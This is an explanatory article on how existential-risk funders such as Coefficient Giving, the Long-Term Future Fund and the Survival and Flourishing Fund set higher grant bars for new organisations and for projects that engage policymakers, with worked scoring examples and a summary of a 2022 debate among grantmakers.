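# How existential-risk funders set standards for grants to organisations and to policy work

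## Who funds existential-risk work, and how is a grant decided?

Existential-risk philanthropy is charitable giving that aims to lower the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its recipients work on risks from engineered pandemics, nuclear weapons and, increasingly, advanced artificial intelligence. They range from single researchers living on a stipend for a few months to organisations with dozens of staff, some of which spend much of their time talking to officials and legislators.

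Funders in this field often ask more of organisations than of single projects, and more of people who deal with policymakers than of people who only study policy. The extra requirements differ considerably between funders, and judging whether they are justified requires knowing what they are in practice.

### The funders and their money

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In a piece for Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna explained that instead of hiring foundation staff, the couple set up a separate project with the charity evaluator GiveWell so that other donors could use its research too. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient directed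 over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that it had given $7 billion to date and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

Only part of this goes to existential risk. According to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds within the effective altruism movement, which seeks to do the most good with limited resources, Coefficient has promised $1 billion in 2026 to the programmes that GiveWell recommends. The remainder is still much larger than what others give. In November 2025 Coefficient made a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which is more than the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its whole 2025 round. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*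 quotes that total from the fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly organises advice for one wealthy man, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $14–28 million for the main round and another $6–12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was much smaller. From 2017 until it closed in the summer of 2026, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 alone. It matters here because its managers often explained in public how they scored applications. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and expects most grants to stay below $150,000.

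Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and also runs funds that take gifts from the public. One is the Emerging Challenges Fund, the subject of *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Two others cover frontier AI and the possible sentience of digital systems. Macroscopic Ventures and the Astralis Foundation are working together on a 2026 call for projects about how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* puts the call's budget at about $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million.

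The newest addition, Lightcone Commons, is a platform where donors can share applications, advice and costs. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched it in July 2026. His launch post gave a tentative list of first-round funders, totalling roughly $24 million: $10 million from Tallinn if others matched it, about $5 million from Moskovitz, about $2 million from the LTFF, and several smaller or anonymous sums. By November the platform's site showed the first round as decided.

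All of these figures could soon look small. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that new wealth from AI companies might add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His figure is based on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion, the bottom of the $37–100 billion range that EA Funds cites from Ransohoff.

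The forecast covers giving of every kind, so it is not a budget for existential risk. It also depends on share prices. Chen (2026) noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public, but Chen's first open question is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. Such a fall would hurt both existing and new donors with stakes in AI.

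### Scoring at the Long-Term Future Fund

Suppose two researchers want $150,000 to spend a year studying how AI companies should report accidents to governments. This would have been a large request at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), where the average grant between March 2022 and March 2023 was $34,600.

In a 2023 post for the Long-Term Future Fund, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh described how the fund decided on grants. One fund manager, called the principal investigator, took charge of each application, weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could then score it too. If the average exceeded the funding threshold, the fund approved the grant.

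The fund's managers desk-rejected some applications, meaning they refused them quickly without a full assessment. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that from January 2022 to April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those that were not desk-rejected. These rates imply that the managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications.

Suppose the accident-reporting project survived and three managers scored it 4, 3 and 1, for an average of 2.67. Between November 2022 and July 2023, when the threshold was 2.5, the researchers would have received the grant. A few weeks later they would not have, because the fund had raised the threshold to 2.9 in response to more good applications and fewer donations.

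A funding bar is usually the level of expected value, or the score, below which a funder would rather keep its money for something else. The bar falls as the budget grows. Zhang and Parikh calculated that a threshold of 2.5 corresponded to spending about $5 million over six months, and a threshold of 2.0, the level before November 2022, to about $7.5 million. They illustrated the tiers with invented but representative grants. With $1 million, the fund might pay a technology policy consultant $50,000 to advise on a new existential-risk division at a US think tank. With about $5 million, it might also pay a legal researcher $2,500 to spend two weeks on antitrust law and AI safety. It would fund a $75,000 master's degree in conflict and security only if it had $10 million. Whatever its budget, the fund would refuse any project that its managers expected to do net harm.

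The scores were less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Managers mostly tried to judge whether an application would clear the threshold, and they took less care over the exact number when the answer was obvious. A 4 did not mean twice the value of a 2. Zhang placed one familiar kind of applicant near the threshold, a recent graduate of a leading university who showed some signs of commitment and above-average ability but whose specific proposal did not excite anyone at the fund. These applicants typically scored just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5.

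In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund returned from rolling applications to fixed rounds, partly to reset its threshold, and kept a fast track for urgent cases with a "substantially higher" bar. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* (2026) gives several reasons for its later closure, including that other funders now cover much of the same ground and that the managers had better uses for their time. Legal risk was another reason. The grants that the fund's head found most exciting often went to individuals, companies or work close to policy, and they created so much legal risk and paperwork for the fund's parent charity that the head had begun to avoid considering some of them. Those applicants in effect faced a second bar that was not reflected in their scores.

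The launch announcement for the Transformative AI Fund contains no scoring scale or threshold. Up to three-quarters of the LTFF's remaining money is being distributed mainly through Lightcone Commons, which has no threshold either.

### Three stages at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient would probably tell the two researchers to try other funders first. It usually prefers first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and would like other funders to make the smaller ones, though people those funders have rejected may still apply to Coefficient.

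Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance describes how it assesses applications. Applicants first submit an expression of interest, a form that should take no more than an hour. Staff look mainly at the plan and the applicant's record and judgement, and aim to answer within three weeks. They seldom explain a refusal. Those who pass usually write a full proposal, which takes another two to six hours, and wait up to three weeks more. If that also passes, a staff member questions the applicants, works through the proposal with them and settles a final budget. Coefficient may also consult outside advisers during the process. It can then fund the project with Good Ventures' money or recommend it to one of more than 20 other philanthropists.

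Coefficient sets no quota of grants. It says it will fund whatever seems promising enough to clear its general bar for the programme, but it publishes no score for that bar. An applicant therefore learns whether a proposal cleared the bar, but not how far short a rejected one fell.

The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient has since moved staff time towards looking for gaps in the field and filling them itself. It expects to issue more calls on AI governance but has not decided when, so for now an applicant often cannot start the first stage.

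### Several judges at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses what it calls the S-Process. To apply, the researchers would need a company, their own charity, or a charity willing to host them. Their application would first go to "speculators", who have budgets for quick grants. A grant from a speculator guarantees entry to the main round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. An evaluator can also let an application in directly, but the fund describes this as rare.

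Within the round, evaluators called "recommenders" assess the projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* records twelve of them in 2025, and twelve were again planned for the 2026 main round. For each project they evaluate, recommenders draw a curve of how much value each further dollar would add, since the first $50,000 may pay for the essential work and the next $100,000 for extras. They then see a simulation of where the money would go, debate it and revise their evaluations. Meanwhile, the funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how far to follow each one, and can make final adjustments to the amounts. The whole process takes six to eight months. The software can combine several funders, but Tallinn was the only one in 2025 and 2026.

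Lightcone Commons grew out of the same software, but it has many funders and drops the entry requirement. The application has four parts: what the applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some logistics. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* states that individuals and companies are as welcome as charities.

Each evaluator then ranks projects in a funding order. For example, an evaluator might recommend funding project Alpha until another dollar there does no more good than a dollar to Beta, then funding both until another dollar to either does no more good than a dollar to Gamma, and so on until the money runs out. Donors can write a similar order for projects, for evaluators whose judgement they want to follow, or for a mix of both. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away.

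If one donor with $10 million to give would support the same $150,000 project up to $100,000, and another with $5 million would support it up to the full $150,000, they split the first $100,000 two to one and the second donor pays the last $50,000 alone. In total, the first donor pays about $66,700 and the second about $83,300.

No donor or evaluator can block another's grant. If the first donor had thought the project worthless, the second could have paid for all of it. The bar at Lightcone Commons is therefore the point in the order where the money runs out. Evaluators cannot know that point in advance, because donors can join, leave or shift their trust until the round ends.

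The two systems share software and some evaluators, and Tallinn is the largest funder of both. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, and Habryka listed both as evaluators for Lightcone Commons, together with Parikh, who had led the LTFF. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz calls the platform a complement to the older fund. But applying to both may give an applicant less of a second chance than it seems to, since some of the same people will read the second application.

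### What a higher bar can mean

A funder that says some types of applicant face a higher bar could mean at least three different rules, and the LTFF's arithmetic helps to distinguish them.

The funder may require a higher score. The project with scores of 4, 3 and 1 passes at a threshold of 2.5 and fails at 2.9. In 2023 the LTFF raised its threshold for everyone because money was short. But holding one class of applicants to 2.9 while the rest needed only 2.5 would require a reason specific to that class, perhaps that its scores tend to be too generous or that its failures do more harm.

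A funder can also keep the same threshold but demand more evidence. If the manager who gave a 1 liked the idea but doubted that the two researchers could carry it out, a good earlier report of theirs might have raised the 1 to a 3 and the average to 3.33, which clears even the higher threshold. Coefficient's stricter standard for unrestricted grants to organisations is largely a demand for more evidence, since it typically reserves these grants for groups with a proven record. A new group needs longer to build such a record than to improve its plan.

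The last possibility is that more people must agree. Of two further projects, one scores 5, 5 and −1, averaging 3.0, and the other scores 3, 3 and 2, averaging 2.67. A threshold of 2.9 admits the project that divides the managers and excludes the one they all quite like. A threshold of 2.5, combined with a rule that rejects any project with a score below 2, does the reverse. Both changes are "a higher bar", but they favour opposite kinds of project. A funder that worries about rare but serious harm has some reason to prefer the minimum-score rule, because the lone −1 may come from the one person who has seen the danger. But the rule also lets a single mistaken sceptic stop a very good project, which Lightcone Commons avoids by giving nobody a veto.

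## Why do organisations face a higher bar than single projects?

Suppose the two researchers who want $150,000 for a year-long study of AI accident reporting instead ask for the money to set up an institute with a director, an assistant and a board. If the study went badly, they would hand in a weak report and look for other work, but a failing institute would probably still exist a year later, with its director asking other donors for money.

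In 2022 Asya Bergal, then chair of the LTFF, said roughly that the fund had a higher bar for organisations because they are more likely than other projects to survive even if the fund's managers later decide they are not worth funding. This was one sentence in a reply to a critic. Bergal gave no figures and did not specify whether the higher bar meant a higher score or only more evidence.

### What lingering costs

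In an example with invented numbers, a grant costs 1, a good outcome is worth 3, and the chance of success is p. A project that simply ends if it fails is worth funding when 3p is greater than 1, so p must be above 33%. If a failed organisation does 1.5 of harm by continuing to exist, the expected value of funding it is 3p − 1.5(1 − p), which exceeds the cost of 1 only if p is above about 56%.

A failed institute can do harm just by staying open. If it carries on for three years, and each year uses up money and staff time that would have been worth 0.5 elsewhere, the harm is 1.5. If it closes after one such year, the harm is 0.5 and the required chance of success falls to 43%.

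But good organisations last too. A successful study is over once it is published, whereas a successful institute may go on to produce a second and a third. If that doubles the value of success to 6, after subtracting whatever later donors pay, the institute needs only a 33% chance of success, the same as the single study, even though its failure would still do 1.5 of harm. With these numbers, a higher bar makes sense only if the extra good from a lasting success is less than twice the harm from a lasting failure. The factor is two because, at a 33% chance of success, failures are twice as common as successes. So a funder who sets a higher bar because organisations persist also needs some reason to think that the bad ones do.

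### Do failed organisations last?

Research on organisations in general offers some support for this. ArtsJournal's *Are we a sector defined by our permanently failing organizations* (2012) describes Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker's work on organisations that carry on although they no longer achieve their goals. Meyer and Zucker found that organisations can perform poorly and still survive for quite a long time, contrary to economists' long-held theory that competition drives poor performers out. They attributed this survival to the people who depend on the organisation, mainly its managers and staff.

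Existential-risk work seems especially exposed to the problem because failure is hard to see. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, its 2026 call for people to found AI safety organisations, warns applicants that nonprofits cannot use rising revenue to judge whether something is working. It adds that the outcome they want, avoiding a catastrophe, is nearly impossible to measure. A director could therefore sincerely believe in a useless programme for years.

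But many nonprofits do close. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, shut down when it could not raise enough money. In *Life, Death, and Zombies*, Searing compared eight cases and found that nonprofits whose missions involve a particular regulation are more likely to close because the mission is complete or obsolete. An institute built around one accident-reporting rule might therefore be less likely to linger than one with a vague and permanent purpose. In *Nonprofits Have Options*, Falk and Martin argue that the nonprofit sector treats survival as a good in itself, partly because funders reward persistence and boards equate closure with failure. If so, funders contribute to the lingering they worry about, and could reduce it in ways other than raising the bar.

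None of this work measures how often failed existential-risk organisations keep operating, or for how long. Grantmakers therefore have to guess, and the 1.5 in the example could be far too high or too low.

### General support and project grants

Coefficient Giving's rule is narrower than Bergal's. Its call for AI governance proposals set a higher standard for general support, which an organisation may spend on anything within its purposes, than for grants to specific projects. Coefficient Giving explained that requests for general support are broader in scope and more complex to assess. It expected an organisation's plans to stay close to its past successes, and advised groups whose plans had changed a lot to ask for a project grant instead. It also looked for orderly accounts, sufficient reserves and a history of finishing work on time and within budget.

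An existing organisation that wanted money for one defined study did not face this extra standard. In fact, Coefficient generally favoured research applicants who worked with a think tank, academic lab or similar institution that could help them plan the work, carry it out and get it read, though it was also open to independent researchers. The two researchers would probably have done best to apply through an established think tank. Funding for their own institute would have been harder to get, since Coefficient discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad or multiple aims, though it would consider one with a single focused project.

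These rules have more to do with what a grantmaker can know and control than with persistence. A good report on accident reporting is decent evidence that the same people can write another. It is weaker evidence that they can run a training course or advise a foreign government, and a general support grant might pay for all of these. The grantmaker therefore has to judge each activity and whether the director will choose well among them.

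A project grant only partly solves the control problem. If the institute had already set aside $150,000 of its own for the study, a grant for the study frees that money for the training course. Project grants therefore give a funder more control over small groups with little other income than over large ones with big reserves.

Some funders are also less able than others to judge organisations. In a public question-and-answer session in December 2020, Oliver Habryka, then one of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, said that if a new group grew to a budget of $1 million a year, the fund could not evaluate its work well enough to justify giving it even half of that each year. The fund was more comfortable with established organisations that other evaluators were already examining, because its managers could talk to those evaluators. Another manager, Adam Gleave, agreed that the process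 was too light for large grants but was more hopeful that the fund could hire people or set up a separate team to handle them. If a funder's bar is high because it has too few evaluators, adding more should lower it.

The fund also had too little money to support many organisations. Habryka calculated that supporting three at $500,000 a year each would take up almost the whole budget, leaving little for the small grants the fund was known for.

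Funding an organisation can also be harder to stop because more jobs depend on it. Gleave noted that the fund's bar tended to be higher for renewals than for first grants, because it deliberately backed projects that were likely to fail and did not want to keep paying for those that clearly had. This works only if managers are willing to stop funding them. A manager may put off ending support for a group of ten, even when its work is poor, because that could end ten jobs rather than one researcher's income. A grantmaker who foresees this has a reason to ask for more evidence before the first grant, when no salaries depend on the decision yet.

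### What a high bar costs

Someone on a one-year project grant has to reapply months before the money runs out, perhaps with only half a year's work to show, and a slow reply can leave them without an income. People with children or mortgages are less likely to accept such terms, so good candidates may never apply. The usual objection to longer grants is that $300,000 promised to one researcher for three years cannot go to a better applicant in the second. This seems fair for individuals but less persuasive for organisations, which have to hire people and sign leases before they can do much. As Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues, organisations need time to expand and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

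If funders turn organisations away, more of the work falls to individuals, who often have less supervision. Gleave thought it hard to do great work independently and wanted a compelling case that no existing organisation would be a good home for the applicant. Other managers worried more about perverse incentives within established institutions, especially universities, and Bergal favoured independent work partly because there were too few jobs for all the capable people who wanted one. Still, a failing individual may be no easier to spot than a failing organisation, since an institute has a board, a payroll and colleagues who might notice that a researcher has produced nothing for months.

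A high bar can also protect established organisations, since a new group cannot build a record of success without money. The LTFF had a related problem. In a comment on Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), a former fund manager recalled that new organisations with substantial budgets took an especially long time to evaluate. The managers were mostly busy people working a few hours a week, so they tended to fund individuals and relied on personal networks and other people's impressions. Applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. An outsider could not have distinguished this bias towards the familiar from a considered judgement about risk.

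The higher bar did not stop the fund from supporting new organisations. Bergal counted that support among the fund's achievements, and named SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, as one of its great grants. The fund's 2022 policy ended with the fund. When EA Funds launched the successor in August 2026, it argued that the field lacks organisations and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. It also expects most of its grants to yield little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. A 56% threshold would therefore rule out most of the grants it exists to make.

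### Staged grants and exit grants

Funders can reduce the losses from failure without turning organisations away, most commonly by paying in stages. In its governance call, Coefficient usually preferred to fund one or two years first and then consider a renewal, possibly a larger one. If clear evidence of success came early, it might add a "top up" before the first period ended.

In the earlier example, suppose the funder pays 0.3 at first and the other 0.7 only if the institute is doing well. Suppose also, generously, that the first stage shows for certain whether the institute will succeed. The required chance of success then falls from 56% to 47%, even if a failed institute still does the full 1.5 of harm. If stopping early keeps a failing institute small enough to do only 0.45 of harm, the required chance falls to 27%, which is lower than for a single project paid all at once. In practice,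 funders learn much less from the first stage. Staged funding also brings back the insecurity that long grants are meant to prevent, since staff spend the first stage unsure whether the second will be funded.

An exit grant, also called a tie-off grant, is a final payment that gives an organisation time to adjust when a funder leaves. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave $300,000 over two years from 2016 to Future of Research, a group working to improve how science is done. It then paid less attention to science policy than it had planned and no longer felt able to evaluate the group's work properly. It made an exit grant of $150,000, equal to one more year at the old rate, while the group looked for other funders. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *When Shift Happens* similarly recommends reducing support over at least a year where possible. Even generous exits can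 cause resentment. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, an article about how foundations end their support, describes a 2021 restructuring at Open Society Foundations, which faced complaints even though it expected to spend $400 million on tie-off grants with up to 18 months of support.

Exit grants help staff and make it easier for a grantmaker to stop funding, but whether they reduce lingering depends on what the money is for. Suppose the funder pays 0.5 to every organisation that fails, the same proportion as in the Future of Research case. If the payment lets staff find other jobs and close the organisation at once, the required chance of success falls from 56% to 43%. If it only keeps the organisation going until another donor appears, and the organisation then lingers just as long, the required chance rises to 60%. An exit grant suits a good group that no longer fits the funder's plans, but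 if a group has failed, it would be better to pay explicitly for winding up.

### Resolution and Project Tailwind

In the summer of 2026, Coefficient made a very different kind of first grant, committing $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on rigorous methods for aligning advanced AI, which means making sure such systems do what people intend. It was established in June and announced the grant in early July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is almost as large as the $168 million that Coefficient committed to all its work on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024.

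According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The base alone is 27 times the usual maximum for a new grantee under the governance call, which is $4 million ($2 million a year for two years).

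The conditions cover about a third of the money. If Resolution cannot recruit enough good researchers, or turns out to need less computing power, Coefficient may keep some of the $52 million. The conditions do not protect Coefficient if Resolution hires well, uses a great deal of computing power and still discovers nothing. The research itself will be hard to judge, because Resolution also aims to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is difficult, so a disappointing result may count as useful.

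Coefficient has another form of control for now because it is Resolution's only funder. If it stopped paying, Resolution would have to find new money quickly or shrink. This makes Resolution less likely to linger for long, but it also leaves the staff heavily dependent on one decision. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown some success, which would make lingering more likely and the staff less dependent on Coefficient.

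Two months later Coefficient launched Project Tailwind. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes scouts who look for potential founders and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful one. This is a long way from discouraging new organisations. The funding comes in three sizes:

| Type of grant | Amount | Purpose and period |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop the idea and build a team, over 9–18 months |
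| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand the organisation, over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Set up an organisation with an outstanding founding team, or expand a proven one |

Founders need not wait for one period to end before asking for more, and might move from pre-seed to seed funding after three months.

At the bottom of this scale, the change is smaller than it looks. Pre-seed grants resemble the first grants in the governance call, and Coefficient Giving still advises founders to talk to people already working on the problem and to consider starting a team within an existing organisation. The earlier discouragement also didn't apply to every programme. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call on technical AI safety had already offered seed funding for new research organisations.

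Coefficient Giving has relaxed parts of its standard for organisations. A new organisation with sufficiently impressive founders can now skip the small first grant, as Resolution did, and be judged on the founders' record instead of its own. Approval is also lighter, since a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving still expects to refuse many good proposals, but it now puts more weight on not missing good organisations, because it believes that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that much more philanthropic money is coming.

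Shorter timelines weaken the case for holding organisations to a higher bar, since a failed institute has fewer important years in which to get in the way. But the expected new money could strengthen it. When a few funders pay for nearly everything, a group that loses their support often has to close. With dozens of new donors looking for somewhere to give, it could easily find another backer and keep staff whom better organisations are struggling to hire. Bergal's worry about organisations that outlast their usefulness may therefore fit the late 2020s better than it fitted 2022.

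## Why do projects that deal with policymakers face a higher bar than policy research?

Bergal's remark about organisations was part of a longer argument about applicants who want to influence governments. In August 2022 Sam Hilton, who had spent two years on policy work in the UK, complained that the Long-Term Future Fund invited policy projects to apply but hardly ever funded new ones. Writing as weeatquince (2022) in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Hilton could find only one such grant in the fund's public reports, made in 2019 to Hilton's own existing project. Hilton also knew of five other applicants who had seemed competent but whom the fund had rejected: someone at an established think tank, three groups hoping to start think tanks and a group planning a mass campaign. Hilton admitted that this evidence was circumstantial, since all five might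 have deserved rejection.

Bergal disputed little of this. She said the fund regularly supported policy research, but her bar was "much higher" for projects that interact with policymakers. The research grants had gone to the Centre for the Governance of AI and to individuals, including doctoral students. She could think of three grants in the past year for work with policymakers, two of them for new projects. She endorsed the higher bar and suspected that many of her colleagues had one too, though she was speaking for herself and not for the fund.

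The two researchers studying AI accident reporting would be doing policy research while they collected cases, compared rules and published their findings. Once they took draft wording to a legislator's staff, they would be doing policy engagement, even if the findings were the same. Most officials will never read a weak report, but a weak briefing uses up an official's time and may affect how that official treats the next visitors. Research and engagement can be hard to separate, because researchers may write a report with one committee in mind, and a legislator may act on a report by researchers who never approached policymakers.

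Neither Hilton nor Bergal said how many people had applied for policy engagement grants, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate from their exchange. The fund's public reports also understated its support for policy work. Habryka explained that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish a write-up, so it often referred the good ones to private donors.

### Four ways to do harm

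Bergal listed four ways that projects dealing with policymakers could do harm. Ian David Moss, who knew something about how at least three funders in the field made decisions, responded to all four the next day, though he said his points applied mainly to Western democracies. Bergal replied two days later.

The most obvious risk is that a project might push a harmful policy. Moss thought the political process offered good protection against this. Lobbyists, agencies, think tanks and the media all try to shape a new law, so a proposal needs support from people with very different interests before it can pass. This often weakens good ideas, but it also stops bad ones. Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to do harm in this way, and said the risk was greater for applicants who were unusually successful at getting policies implemented.

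California's recent AI legislation supports Moss up to a point. State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have made developers test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities before release. Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law* describes massive opposition from technology industry groups, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Wiener's milder replacement, SB 53, became law in 2025, but only after it was weakened further. According to the California Assembly analysis, the changes reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models they use internally. All of these changes helped developers. The legislative process may therefore be better at stopping rules that powerful companies dislike than harmful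 rules that they would welcome.

Bergal also worried that a project could make an important issue partisan. Moss thought that election campaigns were much more likely to do this than ordinary policy work, but noted that concern for the long-term future had not become a party issue even after Carrick Flynn ran for the US Congress in 2022 on effective altruist themes, backed by two of the largest Democratic donors. Bergal accepted that this risk was also very unlikely for most grants. One campaign that ended in a primary is weak evidence, as Moss partly conceded. SB 53 is a little more reassuring, since the California Assembly voted 45 to 7 for it (California Legislature, 2025). The Economic Security Project (2025), whose affiliate co-sponsored the bill, reported support from both parties and from AI companies. But Democrats dominate California's legislature, and the political backlash of 2025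 and 2026 makes the worry harder to dismiss than it was in 2022.

Her third concern was that clumsy advocates would give policymakers a bad impression of everyone who cares about the long-term future. Moss answered that off-putting or incompetent people rarely get far, so they waste the funder's money but do little other damage. He also thought that media coverage and famous allies, including several billionaires, would shape opinion far more than any small project. Bergal was less convinced. In her experience, people who want to talk to policymakers often do get someone's attention, and that person forms an impression whether or not the policy goes anywhere. She seems right, since a committee may have only two or three staff members who follow AI, and one tiresome meeting could influence them all. Famous allies can also become a liability, as happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX,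 whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, collapsed three months after this discussion.

The last item on Bergal's list was "taking up the space", meaning that later groups with similar aims might have to work through the existing one. Moss replied that this could happen with any young organisation, and that a government has far too many points of access for one group to occupy them all. Bergal agreed that the problem was not specific to policy, but she had seen it affect other projects. She thought the obstacle was less a shortage of access to officials than other people's reluctance to start something, because they might assume the job was taken or find it awkward to compete with acquaintances. A new policy institute that fails but stays open can therefore do further harm by keeping a better one from starting, whereas two research reports on the same subject do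 not obstruct each other in this way.

### Small benefits and harm to others

More generally, Moss complained that funders, as far as he could tell, judged these risks by overall impression, without naming specific dangers, estimating how likely each was and comparing the total with the likely benefits. They also almost never considered who would influence the policymaker if they refused the grant.

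Bergal replied that the fund had too little time to quantify the risks of every application, and that she disagreed with Moss mainly about benefits. She could not remember rejecting any policy project that seemed to have a huge upside. In a typical rejection, the policies the applicant wanted to promote did not seem very good, and something about the person or the project also made it risky. Moss accepted that funders should judge such projects mainly on their upside, but he objected to extreme caution where nobody had done the analysis.

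This makes the higher bar seem less significant than it first sounded. A project with little to gain would probably fail an ordinary bar too. The higher bar changes the decision only for a proposal that could do a lot of good and also some real harm, and neither of them described such a case.

Bergal was also cautious because a badly run policy project can hurt other people's policy work. If the two researchers annoy a committee's staff, the next group to visit may get a shorter meeting. The harm falls on that group rather than on the researchers, and a grantmaker may not notice it without asking around. Bergal therefore thought others working in policy had a real stake in her decisions, and she relied heavily on their advice in borderline cases. Hilton pointed out that some projects could lower this kind of risk, such as one that planned to help academics deal with policymakers.

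The fund's own lack of policy expertise may also have contributed to the higher bar. A commenter observed that the four managers listed on its website all had degrees in computer science and no policy experience. Bergal replied that the page was out of date and that Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in policy, was now a fund manager. Another commenter, Jordan Schneider, doubted that "policy" was a single field, since someone who knows Congress may be unable to judge a plan aimed at a federal agency or another country.

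### Habryka's doubts about government

Habryka described himself as probably the fund's greatest sceptic about policy work. He had seen several attempts to get smarter people into government fail, and many people in policy had told him they found it very hard to think clearly inside government institutions. He also thought it was somewhat uncooperative for a movement to seek power by placing its members in official posts, and that doing so damaged the movement's thinking. He took policy applicants' requests for secrecy as a further, mild sign that their work was adversarial. He could see hardly any policy successes that had improved the long-term future.

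Hilton replied that none of the applications had proposed anything like placing people in government, and Habryka apologised for giving that impression. Habryka's doubts probably do not explain the rejections, because Bergal, who assigned the applications, said he had been the main evaluator for almost none of the policy grants, and perhaps none.

Habryka's objections also don't match Bergal's distinction. An analyst who only does research might still find it hard to think clearly inside a ministry, whereas outsiders who brief a legislator and then leave would not have that problem. Habryka wanted every applicant to explain convincingly how they would overcome obstacles that had defeated others. He asked prospective technical AI alignment researchers similar questions, but more gently, partly because he thought a mediocre alignment project would do less harm than a mediocre attempt to influence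 policy. He said he would probably be excited to fund a concrete policy with benefits on the scale of removing lead from the air.

### Were there good policies to ask for?

Bergal had a low opinion of the benefits largely because many of the projects she had rejected were meant to work on AI policy, and she thought that field did not have very good concrete requests to make of policymakers. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had come to a similar view a year earlier. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (lukeprog, 2021), he described hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field. They had reached "very little consensus" about which intermediate goals, such as a particular law, would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would be safer than faster progress.

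If nobody knew which policies would help, funders had a good reason to treat research and engagement differently. Uncertainty about a policy makes a study that might settle the question more valuable and a campaign for the policy less valuable. This reason no longer applies once people know what to ask for.

Hilton thought that point had already come. In September 2022 Hilton returned to the thread with a database of more than 250 policy proposals, and reported never having run short of low-risk AI suggestions, such as more caution in its military use. But a long list does not show that any one proposal is good, and Hilton agreed that UK AI policy had very little chance of reducing existential risk at the time. Hilton's better argument was about other risks. Hilton roughly estimated that AI was three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as engineered pandemics and unknown risks, but that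 UK policy could address those other risks six times as easily. If both estimates were right, the same effort would remove twice as much risk outside AI, and a shortage of good AI policies would be a poor reason to turn down a biosecurity group.

The position on AI itself changed quickly. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, wrote that much had changed in two years and listed a dozen goals that he tentatively thought would improve the odds. In 2025, California passed SB 53, the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI. The law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it.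 New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027, as the news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident.

The two researchers with the accident-reporting study would therefore have had a specific request to make by 2025, and legislators willing to listen. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser also lists government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI and export controls on chips as progress outside the state legislatures. He credits most such progress to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, which is the kind of work Bergal held to a higher bar.

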